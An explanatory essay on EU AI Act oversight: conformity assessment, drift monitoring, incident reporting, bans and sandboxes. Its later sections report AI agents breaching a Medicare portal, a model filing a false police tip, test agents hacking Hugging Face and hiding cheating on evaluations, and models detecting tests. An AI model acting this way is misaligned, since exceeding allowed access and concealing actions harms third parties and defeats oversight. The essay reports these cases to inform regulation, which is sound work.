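The EU already requires a check before release, called a conformity assessment. Malgieri and Pasquale welcomed the idea in the draft AI Act, but they thought the list of high-risk uses was too rigid and objected that providers would not have to publish their justification. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the type of system determines who carries out the assessment.

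| Type of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Most listed uses, including hiring and credit scoring | The provider itself |
| Biometric systems, such as facial recognition | The provider, if it fully applies the EU's harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body, which is an independent inspection organisation |
| Safety parts of regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under its own law, often a notified body |

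A bank that builds its own credit-scoring system would go through these steps:

1. It sets up a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, data handling and dealing with faults, and verifies that these meet the Act's requirements.
2. It compiles technical documentation on the system's purpose, data, design and test results, and compares this with the Act's rules for high-risk systems.
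3. It verifies that the way it developed the system, and the way it plans to monitor it in use, match the documentation.
4. It signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark that also appears on toys and electrical goods, and registers the system in an EU database.

The Act's requirements are general, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, with no figure given. European standards bodies are supposed to turn such phrases into technical standards, and the law presumes that a provider who follows a harmonised standard complies with the requirements it covers. These standards are late. Malgieri and Pasquale also concede that the standards bodies would need investment before they could deal with civil rights as well as engineering. Without a standard, the bank has to decide for itself how much error is appropriate, and no official has to agree before it switches the system on.

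Approval expires even under the Act's strictest check. When a notified body does issue a certificate, it lasts at most four years for a listed use and five for a regulated product, and the provider needs a new assessment to renew it.

### When a change needs a new assessment

A provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The bank would be changing the purpose if it started using its credit scores to choose tenants for flats it owns, but it would not need a new assessment to correct a spelling mistake on the results screen.

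Many systems need regular retraining, and requiring a full assessment each time would discourage providers from fixing them. For systems that continue to learn after release, the Act therefore exempts changes from reassessment if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. A bank using such a system might commit to retraining it every quarter on the latest three years of loans and rejecting any new version that widens the gap in approval rates.

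The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices as well as drugs, has a similar arrangement. Since December 2022, it has been able to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. In the plan, the maker sets out the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, and what benefits and risks they could bring. It can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. The main difference is that FDA staff review the plan, while for a European credit-scoring system only the provider does so before release.

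Neither arrangement deals with drift. If the lender's model goes wrong only because interest rates have risen, that probably does not count as a substantial modification, so the lender does not need a new assessment.

### The provider's duty to keep watching

Article 72 of the Act, on post-market monitoring, is meant to catch this. The provider must monitor the system for as long as it is in use and evaluate whether it still complies. The effort should be proportionate to the risk. Some of the data may come from deployers, the organisations that use the system. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool, for example, will see the tool's mistakes before the provider does.

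The provider has to write its monitoring plan before release, as part of the documentation it checks in the conformity assessment. A weak plan is therefore a defect in the original assessment as well as a problem later. Banks can build this monitoring into the internal controls that financial law already requires.

Zandermann cites Article 72 in describing post-market monitoring as one of the authorities' supervisory functions, but the article places that duty on the provider and does not give the authority a data feed. The Act combines a check before release with monitoring afterwards, as both camps want, but for a credit-scoring system it leaves the bank in charge of both. Malgieri and Pasquale would involve a public body in the check, and Zandermann would involve one in the monitoring.

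### Aviation and medicine after approval

Aviation regulators rely on more than a single check, even though, as Zandermann points out, engineers can specify an aircraft far more precisely than a neural network. After the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a design, the manufacturer must report certain failures and defects, airlines must maintain each aircraft to a schedule, and the FAA can order repairs to every aircraft of that type.

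The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, and regulators around the world grounded the rest. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing, and the AI Act's reliance on providers to assess themselves carries a similar risk. The second crash also shows that monitoring can fail, because regulators had more than four months of evidence from the first and left the aircraft in service.

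Medicine needs checks after a drug's release as well as before, because trials are often too small to reveal rare side effects. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, and its maker tests it on 3,000 people. The chance of seeing at least one case is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 26%, so even a careful trial will probably miss the danger. Once a million people take the drug, about 100 will be affected, and doctors' reports can reveal the pattern. But the trial can show whether the drug works, and it can catch common side effects while only 3,000 people are at risk.

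Zandermann's evidence libraries, described in UNESCO's collection, borrow from the accident and incident data that countries pool through the International Civil Aviation Organization and from the drug-reaction reports in VigiBase. Aviation and medicine are better models for his plan than his opening contrast suggests, because their regulators approve a product first and keep learning about it afterwards.

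### Evidence of change after release

Zandermann's source for the limits of certification also comes from medicine. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes ways to test for drift in models that diagnose patients or predict their risks. It is a position paper that reports no new measurements of drift and leaves out language models. It cites a 2024 review that found plans for surveillance after deployment for only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA. That review concerned gaps in reporting, so some makers may monitor their products without describing it publicly. The paper supports adding monitoring to the FDA's process and cites the agency's own guidance in favour of it, but does not argue for dropping approval.

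Dolin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change. In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relationship to the outcome does not, as when a hospital starts to treat older patients. In label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, as flu does in winter. In concept drift, the relationship between the inputs and the outcome changes. The lender's problem is mainly concept drift, because an overdraft no longer predicts a missed payment as well as it used to.

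Many US hospitals use software that alerts staff to possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) compared the three weeks before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case. Daily alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, so alerts per patient more than doubled. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, since the remaining patients were sicker, but staff still had more alerts to sort through. A test in 2019 could not have measured this effect because doctors had not yet identified the disease.

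Slower changes matter too. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Sharon Davis and colleagues built seven models and tested each on nine later years of hospital data. The models remained good at ranking patients by risk but increasingly overestimated that risk. A lender's model with the same fault would still rank applicants in roughly the right order but would reject more and more people who would have repaid.

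With chatbots, the developer often causes the change. Malgieri and Pasquale mention a 2023 study by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, who asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would achieve, since half the numbers were prime. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse bad ideas. The company withdrew it within days, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users.

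OpenAI's explanation of the episode contains evidence for both sides. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users, which supports monitoring after release. However, some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and the company had no specific test for flattery. A regulator with the power to refuse the update might have made OpenAI investigate those doubts before releasing it.

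According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), recent models often suspect that they are being tested. This is another weakness of tests before release, because it makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

Monitoring also runs into trouble when somebody has to prove that a system has got worse. Dolin and colleagues would have the user of a model set a tolerance, τ, for lost performance. If M₀ is the model's performance before release and M₁ its performance now, their test starts from the assumption that

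M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

and rejects it only when the data show a larger loss. Suppose a hospital's model was right in 90% of 500 checked cases before release and is right in 84% of 500 now, with a tolerance of 5 points. The loss is 6 points, and its standard error is √(0.90 × 0.10/500 + 0.84 × 0.16/500), or about 2.1 points. The hospital can be confident that accuracy has fallen, because 6 points is 2.8 standard errors. It cannot show that accuracy has fallen by more than 5 points, because the extra point is less than half a standard error. If the percentages stayed the same, it would need about 6,100 checked cases from each period to show that at a 5% error rate.

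Checked cases are expensive because a doctor may have to confirm each diagnosis. An average can also hide a decline in one group of patients, so the hospital would need enough checked cases from every group. The problem is worse for lenders, because a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

With only 500 cases from each period, the hospital's model would pass the test and stay in use. A licensing authority could instead require the provider, when it renews its licence, to show that the loss is within 5 points. The provider could not show this with the same cases, so it would have to pay for more checks or withdraw the model.

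## The case for incident reporting and bans

Under both licensing and monitoring, an authority judges a system on evidence of how it performs. In UNESCO's collection, Tereza Zoumpalova of the think tank The Future Society argues that some systems are too dangerous to judge this way, because nobody should release them just so that regulators can learn from them. Her examples include mass surveillance, help with designing biological weapons, and AI that manipulates children. She wants a few fixed prohibitions, or red lines, for such systems. For other systems, she wants authorities to hear about harm early, through reports from providers, complaints from users and disclosures by insiders.

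Her red lines are the main departure from Zandermann's plan, in which the rules adapt as supervisors learn. Red lines are useful because they don't change. A firm knows before it spends any money that it cannot sell a banned product, and officials don't have to wait for data before they act.

Her incident reports fit his plan well because observatory units could act on them and store them in evidence libraries. They also need no live data feed, so a small authority can handle them. But somebody has to notice the harm first, so incident reports would probably miss a pattern like the fictional lender's widening approval gap, which no single applicant can see.

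### From a hazard to a crisis

Zoumpalova uses a four-step scale to show how harm grows, and applies it to an invented case from UNESCO's second training set. The case involves Faux-Face, a technology for making highly realistic deepfakes.

| Stage | Meaning | Faux-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A risk that has not yet caused harm | The software exists, and its potential for misuse is obvious |
| Incident | Contained, local harm | A deepfake of a well-known public figure announces a stock market crash, and investors sell in panic |
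| Emergency | A fast-moving threat that overwhelms normal responses | Losses spread through the markets faster than the usual safeguards can stop them |
| Crisis | Mass harm across borders | Several economies become unstable |

She proposes that the authority intervene in the first two stages by checking whether Faux-Face follows the AI Act's transparency rules. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* explains that these rules now cover deepfakes. The provider must mark the software's output in a form that machines can detect, and anyone who uses the software professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that the result is artificial. The marks help platforms filter out fakes, but a fraudster can remove the marks or choose a tool that never adds them.

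The early stages can also pass too quickly for anyone to intervene. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed down US share prices, which recovered within minutes. A report filed days later would have been too late to stop that fake, but it could help an authority prepare for the next one.

A bigger problem is that the Act's main reporting duty would not cover Faux-Face, because the duty applies only to high-risk systems and the Act does not list deepfake generators as high-risk.

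### What a provider must report

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of the outcomes below. The deadlines come from the *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which reproduces the law's text.

| Outcome | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to a person's health | 15 days |
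| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days, or 2 if the infringement is widespread |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

The reporting deadline runs from when the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. The provider may send an incomplete report and finish it later. It must investigate, but it must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures and must also inform the European Commission.

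The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the aim of reporting as an early warning system that reveals harmful patterns. The rules have a wide reach because they cover harm that AI causes "indirectly". According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, the draft's examples of indirect harm include a wrong medical analysis, the denial of a loan and biased hiring. The fictional lender's rejections could qualify if they broke equality law. Under the Act, firms that already report failures under equivalent EU laws need to report only breaches of fundamental rights, the category that matters most for a lender.

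The definition does not cover hazards, even though Zoumpalova considers the hazard stage the best time to act. If a hospital catches its diagnostic tool's mistake before treating the patient, the Act does not require the tool's provider to report the near miss. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because near misses are much more common than crashes and often have the same causes.

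### A reporting duty with almost nobody to perform it

Article 73 formally took effect on 2 August 2026. A week earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, had postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk and what their providers must do. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The Omnibus did not change Article 73's date, so the duty to report took effect before the rules that determine which systems it covers.

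The amended Article 111 narrows the duty further. Apart from the bans, the Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market before those dates only if its design later changes significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.) A bank that starts using a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and never redesigns it may never have to file an incident report. Drift would not trigger the duty, because the design stays the same.

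Providers also have too little guidance. The Commission was supposed to issue it by August 2025 but published only a draft that September. It had still not published the final version in summer 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

Under a separate duty, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, have had to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office since August 2025. The Office has been able to fine them since August 2026. Zoumpalova's paper describes this duty as if it covered every general-purpose model.

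The Omnibus also changes where some reports go. If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, it will generally report to the AI Office, which passes the information to a national authority. The financial supervisor generally remains responsible for banks' credit-scoring systems.

### Complaints and whistleblowers

Anyone who has grounds to think that a firm has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act does not entitle the complainant to a decision. Zoumpalova suggests web portals and help desks, and she wants authorities to publicise the right to complain as widely as travellers' right to compensation for delays. The comparison is a little optimistic, because a breach of the Act is harder to notice than a late train.

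Insiders can know much more. In MedAIPro, another UNESCO training case, a medical system misdiagnoses some conditions, and former engineers anonymously reveal that the company rushed its validation tests to meet a deadline. Evidence like this could let an authority act before the system harmed anyone, which neither an incident report nor a live data feed would allow.

Zoumpalova wants authorities to include protected whistleblower channels in their reporting systems. She cites a proposal for a dedicated channel at the AI Office, which opened one in November 2025, the month UNESCO published her paper. Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has also protected people who report breaches of the Act. It requires a breach or a reasonable suspicion of one, so it may not protect an engineer who reports a dangerous but lawful system.

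### The bans and the fines

Article 5 has banned eight practices since 2 February 2025:

- manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm;
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in a similarly harmful way;
- scoring people on their behaviour or character where this leads to unjustified treatment;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of them;
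- building facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV;
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- using biometric data to deduce traits such as race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation;
- identifying people by their faces or other biometric features in public places in real time for law enforcement, with narrow exceptions.

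The Omnibus added two more bans, which apply from 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and those that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

A provider breaks the new bans if its system is intended to produce such material, or if the system foreseeably and reproducibly does so and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Under the Omnibus, whether safeguards are adequate depends on the state of the art, and providers are expected to correct reported misuse. A safeguard that is adequate this year may be too weak next year, so the new bans need the continuing supervision that Zandermann recommends.

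The ban on "nudification" apps also suggests that bans don't always spare regulators from learning through harm. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, when the Commission reviewed Article 5 in May 2026, it thought it was too early to judge the existing bans but noticed that they didn't cover these apps. By then the apps were already in widespread use, and legislators banned them because of the harm they had caused.

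A company with a turnover of 10 billion euros can be fined up to 7% of that, or 700 million euros, for breaking a ban. For small firms, the maximum is 7% of turnover or 35 million euros, whichever is lower, so a start-up with a turnover of 2 million euros can be fined at most 140,000 euros.

Breaches of most other duties carry fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of turnover. That tier does not cover Article 73, so the fine for failing to report an incident depends largely on each country's law. For systems under the AI Office, the Omnibus closes this gap by letting the Office fine a breach of any applicable provision.

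### BigBank and RemoteExam

Zoumpalova uses two more training cases to contrast clear violations with borderline ones. In the clear case, BigBank wants to scan the public space outside a branch and identify customers from 50 metres away. She suggests this could break the bans on real-time biometric identification and on scraping faces.

The case is less clear than she implies. The first ban applies only to law enforcement, and a bank recognising its customers is not enforcing the law. The second applies if BigBank uses the footage to build or expand a database of faces. If the system compares passers-by with enrolled customers and then deletes the images, it probably breaks neither ban. Data protection law would still be a serious obstacle, and remote biometric identification is on the high-risk list. But an official who ordered BigBank to withdraw the system under the AI Act's bans could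 well lose in court.

RemoteExam, the borderline case, watches students during online exams and flags behaviour such as looking down. If it infers that a student is anxious or deceitful, it may break the ban on emotion recognition in education. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines allow software that only tracks where a candidate is looking. An authority would have to test what RemoteExam infers, since the supplier could describe the same output as "gaze" or "nervousness". Even if the ban did not apply, the system would be high-risk, because the Act lists software that detects cheating in exams.

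Officials would need technical evidence in both cases. Zoumpalova accepts that authorities must interpret the bans as the technology changes, so her position is closer to Zandermann's than the phrase "red lines" suggests.

### The paper's legal references

Some of the articles Zoumpalova cites do not do what she says. The table compares her use of each with the Act as it stands in December 2026.

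| Article | Her use of it | What it provides | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3(49) | Definition of a serious incident | As she describes | February 2025 |
| 5 | Bans | As she describes, except that BigBank may fall outside them | February 2025; two new bans from December 2026 |
| 20 | Authorities' power to order a correction, withdrawal or recall | A duty on providers of high-risk systems to correct them; the authorities' power is in Article 79 | Article 20: December 2027 or August 2028; Article 79: August 2026 |
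| 50 | Labelling of deepfakes | As she describes, with separate duties for providers and users | August 2026; December 2026 for marking by older systems |
| 73 | Incident reports | As she describes, but she leaves out the general 15-day limit | August 2026, formally |
| 81 | Extending one country's ban to the whole EU | A way to settle objections to a national measure; if the Commission upholds it, every country must act | August 2026 |
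| 83 | Penalties in severe cases | Correction of formal faults, such as a missing CE mark; fines are in Article 99 | Article 83: August 2026; Article 99: August 2025 |
| 85 | Complaints | As she describes | August 2026 |

The mistake about Article 20 matters most. An authority that used it against Faux-Face would be relying on a duty that has not started, binds the provider and never covers deepfake generators. Under Article 79, the authority evaluates a system that it has reason to think poses a risk. If the system breaks the Act, the authority can order the firm to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days, and can restrict the system if the firm does not comply. The mistake about Article 83 is less serious, since she gives the right fines and chapter elsewhere.

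### The Medicare portal and the false tip

Two events in 2026 show how much these rules leave out. In June an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government only learned of it in September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

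In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. Police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

It is hard to find a rule that clearly required either company to report:

- **The EU AI Act.** It covers foreign firms that sell in the EU, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. But Article 73 was not yet in effect, and neither event clearly caused one of the harms in the definition that both reporting duties use.
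- **The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.** OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed this voluntary code, which allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. It comes closest to covering the Medicare case, although a firm could argue that a breach with minor effects was not serious.
- **California's law on frontier AI.** Since January 2026 it has required the largest developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. These mostly involve death, injury or catastrophic risk.
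- **Australia's privacy law.** It requires an organisation to report a serious breach of the personal data it holds. That duty falls on the organisation that suffers the breach, which may not know about it, and not on the company whose agent broke in.

Even a prompt report under the EU's rules would have gone to Brussels, and the AI Office has no clear duty to tell Canberra.

Suppose a law had required OpenAI to tell the Australian government within 15 days of noticing the breach. If OpenAI noticed in June, the government would have known by mid-July. Officials could then have closed the gap in the portal, saved its access logs and checked whether anyone's records were exposed. They could also have warned other agencies to look for similar intrusions.

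The same deadline would have helped less in Philadelphia, where part of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic had noticed the tip. A deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident doesn't make the company look for incidents. If detectives had believed the tip, they could have spent those two months pursuing an innocent person. Earlier detection would also have let Anthropic act sooner. By October it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

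Commission officials said in July, after other hacking incidents, that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) describes one of those incidents, in which agents in an OpenAI test hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, between May and July. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some concealed their attempts to cheat in cybersecurity evaluations. Such concealment is a serious problem for incident reporting, because a provider cannot report what its agents have hidden from it.

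Commentators disagree about whether the Act required a report. OpenAI filed one, but in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubts that it had to. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. One reason for doubt is that the Act exempts testing before a model's release unless it is done in real-world conditions. A company could argue that a closed test remained exempt even after its agents escaped.

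In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the affair as the first real test of the Act's enforcement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic in November.

### What incident databases can show

Until compulsory reports arrive in large numbers, most public knowledge of AI incidents comes from two collections. The AI Incident Database is a non-profit project whose editors review cases that the public submits, mostly from news stories. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which finds incidents by scanning the news automatically.

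Both can establish that a kind of failure happens and help an official find earlier cases like the one on her desk. Neither can show how often AI causes harm, because the number of reports depends on three things:

reports = uses of AI × chance of harm per use × share of harms reported

Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than the year before. Assuming the share of incidents reported stayed the same, the chance of harm per use fell by 22% if AI use doubled, but rose by 30% if use grew by only 20%. The incident count alone doesn't show which happened. The database also over-represents dramatic failures by famous companies, so it may include a chatbot's insult but miss a lender's 14-point approval gap.

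In 2025 the OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents, with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. The European Commission wants its own reporting rules to align with the framework. Shared criteria would help officials match reports of the same fault from different countries, but they would not reveal unreported harms. An authority could get some of the missing information by asking providers how many decisions each system makes.

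### Red lines by the end of 2026

Zoumpalova also wants red lines that apply worldwide. Her employer helped launch the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, with the French centre CeSIA and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. The campaign asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear, verifiable and enforceable prohibitions. More than 300 prominent people, including 15 Nobel laureates, have signed the call.

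With less than four weeks left, governments have announced no such agreement. The UN's next Global Dialogue on AI governance is not until May 2027, and Uuk describes the EU as only beginning to explore a global deal after the US midterm elections. UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation opposes social scoring and mass surveillance, but it is not binding.

Agreement may be easier to reach on some red lines than on others. Zoumpalova distinguishes limits on how people use AI from limits on how AI behaves. A ban on using AI to surveil children resembles ordinary law, because a court can ask what someone did and why. A ban on AI behaviour, such as self-replication or cyberattacks without human control, is harder to write. She gives the example of requiring developers to prove that their systems will not replicate themselves. Nobody can prove this for today's models, which is also the problem with Stuart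 Russell's demand for "proof of safety".

Governments could instead punish a developer after its system crosses the line, but the Medicare breach shows that the victim may not find out for months. To prevent the behaviour, governments would need an agency to decide before release how much evidence is enough, which would make this kind of red line a form of licensing.

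## How regulatory sandboxes work

In a regulatory sandbox, officials can examine a real AI product before anyone can buy it. Agencies that license AI can use this to work out how much evidence is enough, and agencies that monitor AI can work out which signs of trouble to look for.

In an AI Act sandbox, a provider develops or tests an innovative AI system under an authority's supervision for a limited time. The idea comes from finance, where Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened one of the first sandboxes in 2016.

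Supporters in UNESCO's collection expect sandboxes to help both firms and regulators. A firm can ask officials what the law requires of its product while changes are still cheap. Seferi, Rotolo and Billi, in *EU Regulatory Sandboxes for AI*, expect this to lower barriers especially for start-ups and other small firms. The advice is more useful while technical standards are missing. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards planned for the EU's AI Act, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025).

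Sandboxes let officials see how real AI systems behave before they have to rule on one. A firm normally knows far more about its system than the regulator does, and Lorrayne Porciuncula of the Datasphere Initiative says narrowing that gap is one reason for the growing interest in AI sandboxes. But CybeRights (2026), a policy note for authorities, concludes that sandboxes will deliver their expected benefits only if authorities deliberately design them for learning.

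Some regulatory sandboxes suspend rules. On 4 December 2026, EU member states agreed common principles for sandboxes of all kinds, in which firms may get temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). An AI Act sandbox offers only supervised testing with some protection from fines, and a high-risk system tested in one still needs a conformity assessment before anyone can sell it.

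### What the AI Act requires

*Chapter VI* of the Act requires every member state to have at least one national sandbox running by 2 August 2027. Countries can share a sandbox, or join an existing one that gives them equivalent coverage, which should help small countries with few specialists. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also allows the AI Office to open a sandbox for the systems it supervises, such as those that companies build on their own general-purpose models.

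The firm and the authority first agree a sandbox plan, which sets out the project's objectives, conditions, timetable and methods. When the project ends, the authority writes an exit report on the firm's activities, the results and the lessons learned. The firm can use this report in its conformity assessment. Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies must take it "positively into account" but do not have to reach the same conclusions. For a credit-scoring system, which the provider assesses itself, the exit report may be the only evidence that any official examined the system before release.

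Authorities cannot fine a firm under the AI Act if it keeps to the sandbox plan and follows their guidance in good faith. The Act already exempts most testing before release, so this protection matters mainly for tests in real-world conditions. It covers other laws only if the authorities responsible for those laws helped supervise the project and gave guidance. A data protection authority that took no part can still fine the firm up to 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for misusing patients' records.

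The firm also remains liable for damage to other people. If a diagnostic tool misses a tumour during a test, the patient can seek compensation under the ordinary rules, even if the firm did everything the officials suggested. Officials keep their usual powers and can stop a test, temporarily or permanently, if there is no effective way to reduce a significant risk.

*Article 58* leaves the detailed rules to the Commission but requires transparent and fair selection criteria, an answer to applicants within three months, and free participation for small firms except for exceptional costs. Commission staff drafted these rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025). The draft would let authorities recover costs from larger companies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*. The European Parliamentary Research Service's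 *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) notes that the Commission had not adopted any such rules by 1 April 2026, so countries had to start designing their sandboxes without them.

### Personal data and real-world tests

Developers often want to use data that people gave for another purpose, such as photographs of wounds that a hospital took to treat its patients. The European Commission's *Article 59* allows a sandbox project to reuse such data only if the project serves a substantial public interest in one of five areas: public safety and health, the environment, energy, transport and critical infrastructure, or public administration. The firm must show that it needs the data to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and that anonymised or synthetic data would not do. It must keep the data in an isolated environment, must not use them to make decisions about the people they describe,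 and must delete them afterwards.

Private lending is not on the list, so the fictional lender could not use Article 59 to train its model on old customer records, even if it joined a sandbox. However, Article 4a, which the Omnibus added, lets firms process sensitive data such as ethnicity, inside or outside a sandbox, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. If the lender could obtain those data, it could compare its approval rates for the two groups.

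Article 60 covers tests on real people outside a sandbox. The market surveillance authority must approve the firm's testing plan, although in many countries 30 days without a reply counts as approval. Participants must normally give informed consent and can withdraw at any time, and the firm must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A test can last six months and be extended once, by up to six more. Inside a sandbox, the authority agrees the safeguards directly with the firm and can waive the time limit.

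The Omnibus extended these tests to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Under the new Article 60a, countries may also allow tests of AI in products such as cars and aircraft. That article omits the requirement that decisions be reversible, probably because actions such as an emergency stop cannot be undone.

### A start-up goes through the seven stages

Seferi and colleagues work on EUSAiR, the EU project on sandboxes, which proposes seven stages for a firm going through a sandbox. The firm might be a start-up whose software checks a phone photo of a leg ulcer for infection and shows the result to a visiting nurse. Infection often shows as redness, which is harder to see on dark skin, and most of the start-up's training photos show light skin.

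The first stage is pre-participation. The start-up visits a European Digital Innovation Hub, one of a network of centres that help small firms adopt digital technology. The hub checks whether the product raises a real regulatory question and is mature enough for a sandbox. EUSAiR measures maturity with Technology Readiness Levels, a nine-point scale that began at NASA. Levels 1 and 2 cover ideas, levels 3 to 7 prototypes, and levels 8 and 9 products in real use. Each kind of help has a minimum level:

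| Help from the sandbox | Minimum level |
|---|---|
| Guidance on the AI Act, other laws, and risks to health, safety and rights | 2–3 |
| Development, training and testing | 3 |
| Measures to reduce risks; testing in real-world conditions | 4 |
| Preparing the conformity assessment | 5–6 |

The start-up has tried its prototype only on stored photos, which puts it at about level 4. That would be enough for a real-world test, but because the software influences treatment, an authority would be wise to ask for stronger laboratory results first.

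Application and selection come next. EUSAiR adds seven gates, numbered 0 to 6, at which officials decide whether a project may continue. Gates 0 and 1 concern eligibility and risk class. The wound software would be high-risk if medical-device law requires an outside inspection of it, which is likely. Gates 2 to 6 cover technical and ethical evaluation before market entry, but Seferi and colleagues do not specify the requirements for passing each one. They want officials to also consider a firm's funding and market potential, because a good product can fail if its maker runs out of money.

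In the preparation stage, the two sides write the sandbox plan. It might allow 300 patients, require a nurse to examine every wound regardless of the software's result, and stop the test if the software misses too many infections. The authority also has to work out which other laws apply. EUSAiR compared the services a sandbox should offer with what existing EU support bodies provide. It found that innovation hubs can train firms in the AI Act, testing facilities can run trials, and AI Factories offer computing power, but that no existing body helps firms comply with data protection and other laws or brings in the authorities that enforce them. Seferi and colleagues conclude that AI authorities must develop this capacity themselves.

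The start-up needs old hospital photos, which are health data, and must also comply with medical-device law. It can rely on protection from fines under data protection and medical-device law only if the relevant authorities take part in the sandbox. The AI Act requires a sandbox to involve the data protection authority when a project uses personal data, but it does not provide the staff needed for that cooperation.

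While in the sandbox, the start-up retrains its software on the hospital photos and checks it at one of the EU's testing and experimentation facilities. These facilities cover only four sectors, including health but not finance, so the fictional lender would have to test elsewhere.

Nurses then try the software on the 300 patients, 60 of whom have infections. It detects 44 of the 48 infections on light skin (92%) but only 8 of the 12 on dark skin (67%). If the software worked equally well on both, chance would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time. The result is worrying but imprecise, because with only 12 cases, the true rate for dark skin could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 90%.

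At the fifth stage, evaluation and exit, officials could extend the trial to collect more cases or end it and record the problem. The exit report should give the figures for each group, since the overall detection rate of 87% would hide the gap between them. If the start-up adds photos of dark skin and does better in a second trial, it moves on to post-participation, with follow-up and continued support. The start-up can take the exit report to a notified body, which still carries out its own assessment.

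The last stage is reporting and monitoring. The authority must publish at least a summary of its annual report on the sandbox, including incidents and lessons, so the next firm with a skin-imaging product could learn to test for this problem from the start. None of the seven gates gives the start-up permission to sell. Seferi and colleagues write that the gates can help authorities decide whether a product is ready for the market, but under the Act that still depends on the conformity assessment.

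### Why people may not trust a sandbox

EUSAiR organizes its stages mostly around the firm. Porciuncula is more concerned with the people who need to trust that a sandbox protects them, such as patients and borrowers.

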